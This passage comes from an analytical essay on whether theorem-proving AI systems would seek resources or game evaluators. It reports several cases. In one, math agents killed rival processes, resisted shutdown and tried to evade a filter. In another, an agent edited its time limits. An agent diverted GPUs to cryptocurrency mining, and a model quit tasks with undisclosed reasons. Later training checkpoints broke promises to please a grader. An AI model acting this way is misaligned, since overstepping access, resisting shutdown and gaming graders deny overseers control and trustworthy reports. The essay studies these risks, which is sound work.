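That last assumption makes the model an odd fit for the Riemann hypothesis story, which the paper cites to show that some people find Omohundro's claim intuitively obvious. An agent that finds the best plan without effort does not need a faster computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited abilities would begin to take resources. They suggest that only such agents may have an incentive to acquire computing power, and they leave this for future research. The theorems therefore support the general claim that useful resources are worth taking, but they do not cover computing power, the resource a theorem prover is most likely to want.

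People can also easily overstate what a proof about a toy model establishes. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a plain-language summary, at first described instrumental convergence as proven. A reader objected that nobody can prove it because it is not a mathematical fact. In the reader's view, people can only build models in which something like it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and whether the model resembles reality. The reader still expected instrumental convergence to appear in a wide range of models and to matter in practice.

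The philosopher David Thorstad is more critical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he found it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and compared this to grinding coffee beans every morning without a thought for their welfare. He added that the argument for catastrophic risk is meant to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about people. He also objected that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight on the human region in the Bit Universe. Designers choose that weight and could make it large. They could also give the agent bounded utilities or make it risk-averse. These suggestions are reasonable, but a designer has to add each one. If the objective is only to prove a theorem, the weight on everything else is zero. The case is less clear for a solver built from a language model, since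 its training may already have given it some concern for people or for rules.

### From most goals to one goal

A more recent theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), is about agents with unknown goals and how many possible goals are best met by keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying somewhere in the room is best in the other four.

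Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of possible futures containing a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options. They also conjecture that very patient agents will usually accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026) stresses in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this conjecture goes beyond the theorem, which is about options and shutdown.

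He also argues that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most possible goals favour going there. If agents would really do this, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sensible agent might see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

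Thorstad also objects to counting because an agent acts on the goals it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have been one. To predict that an AI system will avoid shutdown, we would need to know that its training could easily have given it different values, and the theorem does not model training.

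Tarsney offers the best reply. He describes an agent's situation as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about, and says the agent gains power when that set grows. In the strongest case, the set grows in every direction, so the agent can do better whatever its goals are. Tarsney proves that every expected-utility maximiser with any preferences at all will then choose the larger set, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. He gives computing power as one possible example, but admits that treating it as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

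This argument avoids the problems with counting. It applies to the agent's actual goal, so the other goals it might have had do not matter. The agent also has no special reason to prefer Dreamland, because many sheep-counting states do not let it achieve anything it could achieve outside.

Tarsney also concedes that this predicts little in practice, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second option, because the first would give it only an 11% chance. If the agent instead fears exactly one outcome, it prefers the first, because the second would leave an 8% chance of disaster.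 Nobody can say which option gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

For a formal task, we know the intended goal. A solver whose only goal is its proof ranks its options by how likely each is to produce that proof. We can then put a number on Tarsney's "small enough" risk, which is the highest q in the table. If this goal leads to resource-seeking, we don't need to show that most goals do.

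This reply doesn't answer Thorstad's point about scale. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. A solver that borrows an idle server has not disempowered anyone, and Tarsney notes that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. The calculation behind the gamble supports small acts like this much more strongly than it supports converting the Earth into computers.

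Thorstad also expects that advanced systems will understand why some methods are unacceptable. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence against the crudest stories, in which a machine follows an absurdly literal reading of its instructions. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it found an unassigned server deep into a long task, because taking the server would be a much smaller wrong and nobody would have asked the model to think about ethics.

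### A theorem needs proving only once

A finite goal can still take any amount of work to reach. Proving a theorem is a finite goal, or "once-off" in Yudkowsky's term, because nothing is left to do once a proof exists. In the Bit Universe, this distinction separates an agent that burns a whole region from one that burns a single bit. But the machine in the Riemann story dismantles the Earth because it has not found a proof yet, so the objection that its goal is finite mainly concerns what happens after it finds one.

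Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence*, as he did about paperclips, that the machine is never completely certain of success, so it keeps checking. Formal proofs make that doubt very small but don't remove it. The proof checker could have a bug, the memory could have an error, or the formal statement might not quite match the theorem people meant.

Suppose the solver puts the chance of some such fault at one in a million, an independent check would catch nine in ten of these faults, and the solver could repair half of those caught. The first check then raises its chance of success by 0.45 in a million, and each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before. If the solver has no other use for the time and computing power, Bostrom is right that it should never stop checking. But all the checks it could ever run are together worth only half a millionth of the value of the proof. If the resources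 for a single check are worth more than that to the solver, even the first check is not worth running.

This fits what Bostrom wrote, since he made an exception for machines with a special kind of motivation or a penalty on far-reaching effects. It also shows that a small exception is enough. But the objective must weigh resource use against the chance of finding a proof. If low resource use only breaks ties between plans that are equally likely to succeed, the solver will use any amount of electricity to remove the slightest doubt. Threatening to switch off the solver is no substitute for a penalty on resource use. Switching it off after it has delivered the proof does not take the proof back, so the threat does little to restrain a solver whose only goal is the proof.

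A confidence threshold is another way to end the checking. The solver could stop as soon as it is 99.9% sure of its proof, so with a one-in-a-million doubt it would stop at once. This works only if the solver can reach the threshold with its own equipment. If that equipment can make it only 99.99% sure and the threshold is 99.9999%, the solver has a reason to look for more equipment.

A threshold also doesn't restrict how the solver reaches it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or carrying out any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. They warn that building another powerful agent to pursue the goal would certainly be good enough. A satisficer has no particular reason to choose that plan and no reason to reject it.

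In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a way to make a limited goal encourage good behavior. He imagines a machine that values a series of secret codes, which its operators hand over one at a time while it cooperates. The first code is worth 99% of all the value the machine could ever get, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and cooperating carries less than 1%, the machine should cooperate. The extra risk to the first code would lower the machine's expected value by almost one percentage point, while securing all the later codes could protect at most one point, most of which it expects to receive anyway. Making later rewards nearly worthless is close to the idea behind myopic training, which a later section covers. Bostrom's main worry was that the machine might trust its operators so little that taking the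 codes would seem safer than waiting for them.

Thresholds and rewards for success also give no guidance about when to give up. Some statements are false, and some can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms in use, so a solver that stops only when it is 99.9% sure of a proof might never stop. A penalty for each unit of computing works better. A solver that learns from its failed attempts should lower its estimate of λ as they accumulate, and once the expected benefit of another unit is less than the penalty, it should report that it has not found a proof.

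## What systems given formal problems have done to get computing power and time

A solver that would benefit from more computing power may still never try to get it, so the argument needs evidence about what real systems do. Few documented cases are directly relevant, and only one involves systems that were working on mathematics when they acted against whatever was competing with them for computing power.

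### Mathematics agents in one workspace

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a collection of test results published with the model in June, describes independent Mythos 5 agents that were given mathematics problems. The software that launched them sometimes started several in the same directory by mistake, so they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could send requests. Many of the agents shut down the processes of others in their directory and tried to keep their own from being shut down. Some wrote scripts to kill duplicates in the background. Some also tried to evade a filter that they blamed for the shutdowns, although no filter was responsible.

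Two of the four premises, Dependence and Reach, clearly hold here. The agents' work depended on shared equipment, and they could run commands that changed who got to use it. They were given a set of mathematics problems and ended up attacking other programs, though they were not superintelligent and had no robot to control.

Agents that share a computing limit have a reason to fight over it only if each one's goal is for its own run to succeed. Suppose ten agents share a limit of ten units of computing. Each gets one unit, but an agent that stops the other nine gets all ten, which is the gamble described in the previous section. On a problem where λ is 0.1, having all ten units raises the agent's chance of a proof from 9.5% to 63%, so the attempt improves its odds unless it has more than about an 85% chance of ending in failure. But if all ten are working on the same theorem and any proof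 will do, they already have a 63% chance between them, so stopping the others doesn't help the person who set the problem.

Selection is harder to establish. Engineers often kill stray copies of a program, and language models are trained on a great deal of text by engineers. An agent that had picked up this habit would kill duplicates whether or not doing so helped with the mathematics. The habit is a weaker explanation for the agents' efforts to survive. A killed process cannot finish a proof, and Omohundro gave the same sort of reason for expecting his chess robot to resist being turned off. Anthropic's account does not compare how many problems the winners and losers of these fights solved, which would help distinguish these explanations.

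Counting agents also overstates the evidence, because copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Many Mythos 5 agents fighting in one faulty workspace are therefore closer to a single observation than to many.

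### What Anthropic concluded from it

Anthropic described such fights as very rare. Its automated monitoring, which covers most internal use of its models, found the one case among events that together made up less than 0.01% of the responses checked. That percentage is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has the opportunity, because most responses involve no rival process to kill. A more useful figure would be the share of workspaces with rival processes in which a fight occurred.

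The monitoring detected no long-running deception or evasion of oversight. Anthropic's staff also used other models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals. All the actions they found were at least roughly directed at solving the task. The company took a similar view in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of that report, paraphrases the company's position as saying that the models are not misaligned beyond trying to do a good job at the task they were given.

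This is reassuring about the danger that a model has aims of its own and is waiting for a chance to pursue them. But the machine in the story of the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe has no hidden aims. It takes the solar system apart because it is trying to do its assigned task well. A model that breaks rules only to do its task is doing what the instrumental argument predicts, on a very small scale.

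There are also reasons to treat the monitoring results with some caution. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic makes too much of its assurance that the models' bad actions served assigned goals. He points out that the company failed to notice when models in one of its own evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. A retrospective review that followed incidents at OpenAI revealed this. The monitoring system's second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards genuine cases, including most of those in two kinds of test, so there may have been more fights between mathematics agents than the one known.

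Anthropic became less confident over the summer. When it released the successor model Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations.

During one capability evaluation, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed. It set up a workaround that might give it access later, and told the user what it had done. But when Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity during some reckless or destructive actions, it found signs that the model represented them as transgressions while carrying them out. Thorstad expects advanced systems to understand why some methods are unacceptable, and Mythos 5 apparently did understand in these cases but acted anyway.

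Early users complained that Mythos 5 stopped work on complex tasks before finishing, for no clear reason. Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity found cases where the model attributed stopping to fatigue or to a limited token budget (the amount of text it could process) without telling the user. A system that pursued only success would have used its remaining budget, then looked for more. Mythos 5 sometimes gave up early, so its training did not select for success alone.

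### How fights over shared machines end

In the August study, Anthropic examined the same kind of conflict under more controlled conditions. It told three copies of one model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. Each copy started without any information that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each of several Claude models.

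Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended when one agent locked the others out, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings across the models, agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

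The programmers' 98% rate of making peace does not necessarily apply to the mathematics agents. The three programmers had incompatible goals, since the shared program could end up in only one language. The mathematics agents had less reason to fight, because in principle they could all have succeeded, but they fought anyway. The programmers were also fighting over the program they were working on, while the mathematics agents were fighting over the means to do their work. The study mainly suggests that a capable model can recognise another agent's motives and back down, given a few hours and some way to communicate.

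In some Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later reversed it. In several others, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned about how to propose measures that would look neutral but still favour it. The losers then gave up the program, and so abandoned their users' instructions. This is a mixed result for the argument about resources, because the agents found a peaceful way to decide who got the machine, but at least one of them still chose its proposals to help itself win.

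Another experiment in the same study is closer to a contest for computing time. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000.

All four premises plausibly hold for each agent in the queue. Its jobs need the shared system, its requests affect who gets a turn, and asking more often than the others improves its chances. This hurts all of them, because the requests themselves use up the capacity. The result doesn't require any agent to want power over the others. Although the work was not a formal task, an agent running a proof search that has to wait for a shared server would have much the same incentive.

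### A time limit in an experiment script

An older case became a standard example of a machine trying to get more time. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI described *The AI Scientist*, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper on the results. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiments faster.

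Critics noted that the system may have edited only its own experiment script. If a separate program ran the script and enforced the time limit, changing the number in the script would have gained the system nothing. The case would still show Dependence, because the system needed time and tried to extend the limit, but it would not show Reach.

The case is weak on Selection as well. People who write experiments routinely raise the time limit when a program runs out of time. A language model that continues the work as a programmer would is likely to do the same, whether or not it has any representation of why the limit is there. Other mistakes by the same system fit this explanation. In one run it wrote a script that kept launching new copies of itself until a person intervened, and in another it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both mistakes used a lot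 of resources without helping the research, and a system that was good at judging when resources were useful would not have made them.

*The AI Scientist* showed in 2024 that a system with access to code might respond to a time limit by editing it. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because the agents of 2026 are much better at operating computers and the evidence from them is stronger.

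### Computing power diverted to mining

The case that most resembles the thought experiment on the surface comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how its researchers trained ROME, an agent that carries out programming tasks by running commands. During training, the company's firewall raised alarms about traffic from its own servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder, but then matched the times of the alarms to episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had got outside its intended restrictions and diverted graphics processors, the chips used for training, to mining cryptocurrency.

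Mining cryptocurrency means performing calculations in return for digital coins. The researchers described the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools, but instrumental behaviour serves a goal, and it is hard to see what goal mining served here. The agent could in principle have bought more computing with the coins, but it would have had to receive them, spend them and use the result before its task ended, and there is no evidence that it did any of this. The immediate effect was to take processors away from the training run.

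Training on success doesn't obviously explain the mining either. In the earlier example, the solver's habit of sending a command for a second computer spread because runs with the command succeeded 1.5 times as often. For mining to spread that way, runs with mining would have to complete more programming tasks than runs without it. If mining made no difference to the tasks, training would neither strengthen nor weaken it. The agent might have tried mining because text about servers contains many accounts of people breaking into them to mine coins.

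ROME therefore strongly supports Reach, because a system under training changed what expensive hardware was doing. It gives very little support to Advantage, although "AI seizes processors" sounds like the thought experiment come true. The mathematics agents did something far less dramatic, but their actions were plausibly connected to finishing their work.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

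Alpöge's timeline of work on the task from the story covers about six weeks. It begins on October 6, 2026, with a related result that OpenAI announced that day, and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis. Independent checkers confirmed the Lean proof in November.

The work was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which settles an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that nobody knew how to adapt to whole numbers. Alpöge found a possible substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In the letter that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge gives Claude's answer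 as √X when the sum over primes has length X, and says it would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a newspaper report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. The comparison fits the beginning of the work better than the end. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the finish, and admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out.

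Public accounts give only indirect evidence of how much computing power the proof took. Techno-Science puts the finished proof at 175,187 files, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gives its size as roughly 239 million bytes. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a token of English is about four bytes. At that rate, writing out the final proof once would take about 60 million tokens. For comparison, a team of 45 agents in Anthropic's August study used 27 million tokens to look for flaws in software. The true total for the Riemann work must be higher, perhaps by a very large factor, because this estimate leaves out Claude's reasoning and every failed attempt. Some of the code may also have come from programs that generate Lean automatically, in which case Claude wrote fewer than 60 million tokens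 of the final proof. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the work took a lot of computing power, though far less than a planet converted into computers would provide.

It is also unclear what Claude could do on its own. International Business Times noted that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of the model he used. Seventeen million lines in six weeks is about 400,000 lines a day, far too many for a person to copy by hand, so some automatic system must have been saving files and running the checker. Claude might have operated that system freely, as Liu and colleagues' agent did, or it might have produced text for a fixed routine to handle, as in LEAP. It could have done much more on its own in the first case.

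Neither Techno-Science nor Understanding AI mentions unauthorised use of resources in its account of the proof, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. This silence is only weak evidence that there was none, because reporters were writing about the mathematics and the mathematician. The fight between the Mythos 5 agents became public because Anthropic used automated monitoring on its internal traffic and published what it found, and a journalist could not have discovered it by reading a proof.

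### Did the thought experiment fail its own test?

One reading of these events is that the thought experiment's prediction was wrong. For decades, people had used proving the Riemann hypothesis as the example of a seemingly harmless request with catastrophic results. When someone finally asked a machine capable of proving it to do so, the machine produced a proof without destroying the Earth.

The proof also casts doubt on the story's assumption that a clever machine needs only more computing power to find a proof. The decisive step seems to have been an idea about how to carry an old argument over to whole numbers, and a solver that can find a better idea has less need of more computers. Masullo's rival proof, still a draft of some 900 pages, raises the same doubt, since its author worked without AI for almost twelve years.

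The other reading is that Advantage never applied. Alpöge worked for a company with a great deal of computing power and could presumably ask for more. A solver whose user will supply what it needs has no reason to take it and risk being stopped. Alpöge also chose the direction of the search and supplied the context that Yudkowsky said designers lose when they make a proof the machine's supreme goal. Before announcing the result, Alpöge messaged "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to ask whether that was allowed. On this view, the events involved a well-supplied mathematician with a very good assistant, so they did not test the story's case of a machine left alone with a goal.

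This has some merit, but it can become an excuse. If defenders of the argument conclude after every harmless outcome that a premise must have been false, no outcome can count against them. It is also not clear that Advantage was absent. A solver acts on its own estimate of its chances, and before the proof appeared, the problem looked close to hopeless. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude, asked about the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days, answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

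If the solver had shared that view, ten times the computing would have raised its estimated chance of success from 0.05% to about 0.5% in the exponential model. If nothing else mattered to it, seeking the extra computing without permission would have been worthwhile unless the risk of being stopped was about 90% or more. But the gain is less than half a percentage point, so even a slight reluctance to break rules, equivalent to a penalty of half a point, would have been enough to prevent it. Claude may therefore have had something to gain and been restrained by its training, or it may never have had the opportunity. Either could explain the lack of a known incident, even if Alpöge had not met every need in advance. The published record does not show which explanation is correct.

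The proof should change people's minds by different amounts, depending on which version of the argument they held. Suppose someone gave even odds to two views, one that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have a 90% chance of grabbing resources, and the other that it would have a 5% chance. If any incident would have become public, hearing of none should reduce their confidence in the first view from 50% to about 10%. If an incident had only a half chance of becoming public, their confidence should fall only to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on whether an incident would have become public. Everyone would have noticed the conversion of the solar system into computing hardware, so the planetary version of the prediction has clearly failed for this machine. A borrowed server is much easier to miss, so the proof is little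 evidence against resource grabs on that scale.

The conditional version, in which a solver seeks resources if all four premises hold, is almost unaffected because it did not predict an incident in a case where people supplied the computers. That is a reason to think it more defensible than the famous story, but it also means the proof should not count as support for the conditional version.

Yudkowsky did not find the outcome comforting. Understanding AI reported that he called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet fit for a weapon. In the fuller statement Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can reliably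 test, including improving AI.

This worry is about what comes next, so Claude's apparent good behaviour while proving the theorem doesn't answer it. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote a mostly reassuring passage about how a machine able to rebuild the solar system would behave. In 2026, he was concerned with how quickly machines might become that capable.

Understanding AI raised the possibility that Yudkowsky is wrong about how far the ability extends. Skill at the hardest mathematics may not carry over much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, there is good reason to doubt that the proof brings a general superintelligence much closer. That limit would be less reassuring about computing power, because a solver gets it mainly by writing and running code.

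## Influence over the evaluator

A solver's computing power and time affect whether it finds a proof, but the evaluator decides whether to accept its answer. If success means the evaluator's approval, a solver can raise its chances by influencing the evaluator instead of working on the problem, even when the problem has no solution.

### The truth of a result and the verdict on it

Whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists is a mathematical fact, and nothing that happens on a computer can change it. But a proof checker's acceptance of a file, or a referee's approval of a paper, is a physical event. A valid proof can cause that event, but so can a bug in the checker or a careless referee.

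The truth of a mathematical statement doesn't change while evaluators decide whether to accept its proof, which can take years. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that on November 22, the day after the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it considers paying only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

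The existence of a proof is useless as a goal because no action affects it, so a solver must aim at an event it can affect. A truth-directed solver aims to write a valid proof, while a verdict-directed solver aims to get the evaluator to accept what it writes. Tampering with the evaluator does not help the truth-directed solver, because an invalid proof stays invalid even if a broken checker accepts it.

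The exception is an evaluator that also controls the solver's resources, for instance by ending the run after ten rejections. A truth-directed solver then has an instrumental reason to avoid rejections, because they can shorten its run. It also still has every reason to seek computing power, so giving a solver the right aim removes only one of the pressures on it.

A verdict-directed solver chooses between honest work and interfering with the checker according to which is more likely to get its proof accepted. Suppose interference has a 30% chance of getting a false proof through and otherwise fails. On the easy problem in the earlier model of difficulty and pressure, honest work succeeds 99.3% of the time, so interference would greatly reduce the solver's chances. On the hard problem, honest work succeeds 1% of the time, so interference is thirty times as likely to succeed.

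If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so more computing power cannot help the solver find one. This removes the usual reason for wanting more computers. A truth-directed solver that has realised no proof exists should report that it failed. A verdict-directed solver can still succeed, but only by influencing the evaluator.

### What training rewards

Developers cannot reward truth directly, because the training procedure receives only a grader's scores. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns high scores from that grader.

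It doesn't follow that training produces verdict-directed solvers. Suppose a solver attempts 10,000 problems and the grader judges 9,997 of them correctly. On those, equally able truth-directed and verdict-directed solvers write the same proofs and earn the same rewards. Their rewards can differ only on the other three, and only if the verdict-directed solver spots and exploits the grader's mistake. With a perfect grader, their rewards would never differ, and which solver training produced would depend on other things, such as which aim is easier for the network to learn.

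Training, however, favours a solver that aims for the grader's approval over one that aims for the correct answer. When these aims lead to different answers, the approval-seeking solver scores higher unless it has misjudged the grader. Grading mistakes therefore reinforce seeking approval, and correct grading doesn't offset this because both aims then favour the same answer.

A system can also acquire an aim that is neither of these. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a theorem prover might learn to write files that resemble those that usually pass, without representing validity or a checker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*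 argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several related motivations, which carry different risks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Both aims lead to the same behaviour under a good grader, so watching a model work will not reveal which one it has. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour changes in this way.

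The researchers taught models the grader's preference through thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because capable models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the grader's preference determines how the model writes code, the two copies should write in opposite styles.

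The parties had to have conflicting preferences. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user. The preferences were about trivial points of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice made the code better.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced later checkpoints more than earlier ones. When the researchers set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the differences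 changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everybody.

Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its coding task. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the opposite.

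| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the researchers changed any of its beliefs, so it normally broke the promise. This behaviour barely changed when it learned that leadership wanted honesty, but nearly disappeared when it learned that the grader did.

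The method seems to measure something real, though imperfectly. Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points in the original model to 86. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. A model that they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The trend across the o3 checkpoints was also weaker and less certain on two of those sets, and they could not establish why.

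None of these tasks involved proving theorems, and OpenAI took the checkpoints from a run without the safety training that a released model would get. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a system more verdict-directed, but it does not show how verdict-directed any particular theorem prover is.

### Why a proof checker makes a good evaluator

If developers cannot be sure of a solver's aim, they can choose an evaluator whose approval is hard to get without a correct answer. Proof checkers are the best example, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro built a safety proposal on them in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a short, simple program can check one, so people can trust a valid proof even if they have no reason to trust the machine that wrote it.

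A human referee gets tired, skips steps that look routine and may give a confident author the benefit of the doubt. Hindustan Times describes Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". Eloquence doesn't affect its verdict, so a solver that aims for a passing verdict usually has to do the mathematics.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis exceedingly likely to be correct but said that no human understands it yet. The Lean community could still certify it within a day by relying on several checks, each of which ruled out a different kind of failure.

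One way to cheat in a proof is to assume the result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed in a public log that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof file might also depend on something peculiar to the computer that produced it, but an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly.

To guard against bugs in Lean itself, the community ran other checkers, including nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. According to the joint statement quoted by Mint, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

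Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. How unlikely that is depends on whether their failures are related. Suppose each of three checkers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a given false proof. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a fault in a shared component makes them all accept it, adding more checkers that use that component cannot bring the risk below one in ten thousand. For example, checkers that read the same exported copy of a proof all depend on the program that exported it. For the Riemann proof, Lean's official kernel had also accepted each module separately.

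### What a checker leaves open

An error rate per proof is a sensible measure when people write proofs in good faith, but it can badly understate the danger from a solver that is looking for errors. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times notes. A search that tries millions of strange constructions could still find a bug that affects one honest proof in a million, and a verdict-directed solver would keep any construction that passed.

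Using several checkers therefore helps most when the solver has not been able to practise on all of them. A solver trained against one kernel may have learned its quirks, but it would still have to get past checkers it has never encountered. According to Lean's project news, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of independent checkers, opened in April 2026. Public testing should help people find and fix bugs, although a solver with internet access could study the same checkers.

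A proof checker with no bugs can still accept a proof that doesn't settle the intended question if the formal statement is wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove that a quantity *a* is never smaller than a quantity *b*, and writes this in Lean as *a* − *b* ≥ 0. If both are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the statement is true whatever *a* and *b* are. Lean's kernel will correctly accept a very short proof of it. The mistake is in the translation of the question into Lean, and the kernel checks only the proof of the translated statement.

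Contributors to a Lean community discussion mention purported proofs that change the theorem's statement or assume extra axioms. One recommends fixed challenge files that give everyone a clear target. Someone other than the solver should control these files, because a solver may change the statement, as the prover built by Liu and colleagues sometimes did when it found a statement to be false.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude to have stated the problem fairly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before any proof existed. unwire.hk reports that the verifiers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's definition exactly.

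Disinterested experts rarely write the statement of a new result in advance, so people have to read the solver's own statement. That is still much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which anyone checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

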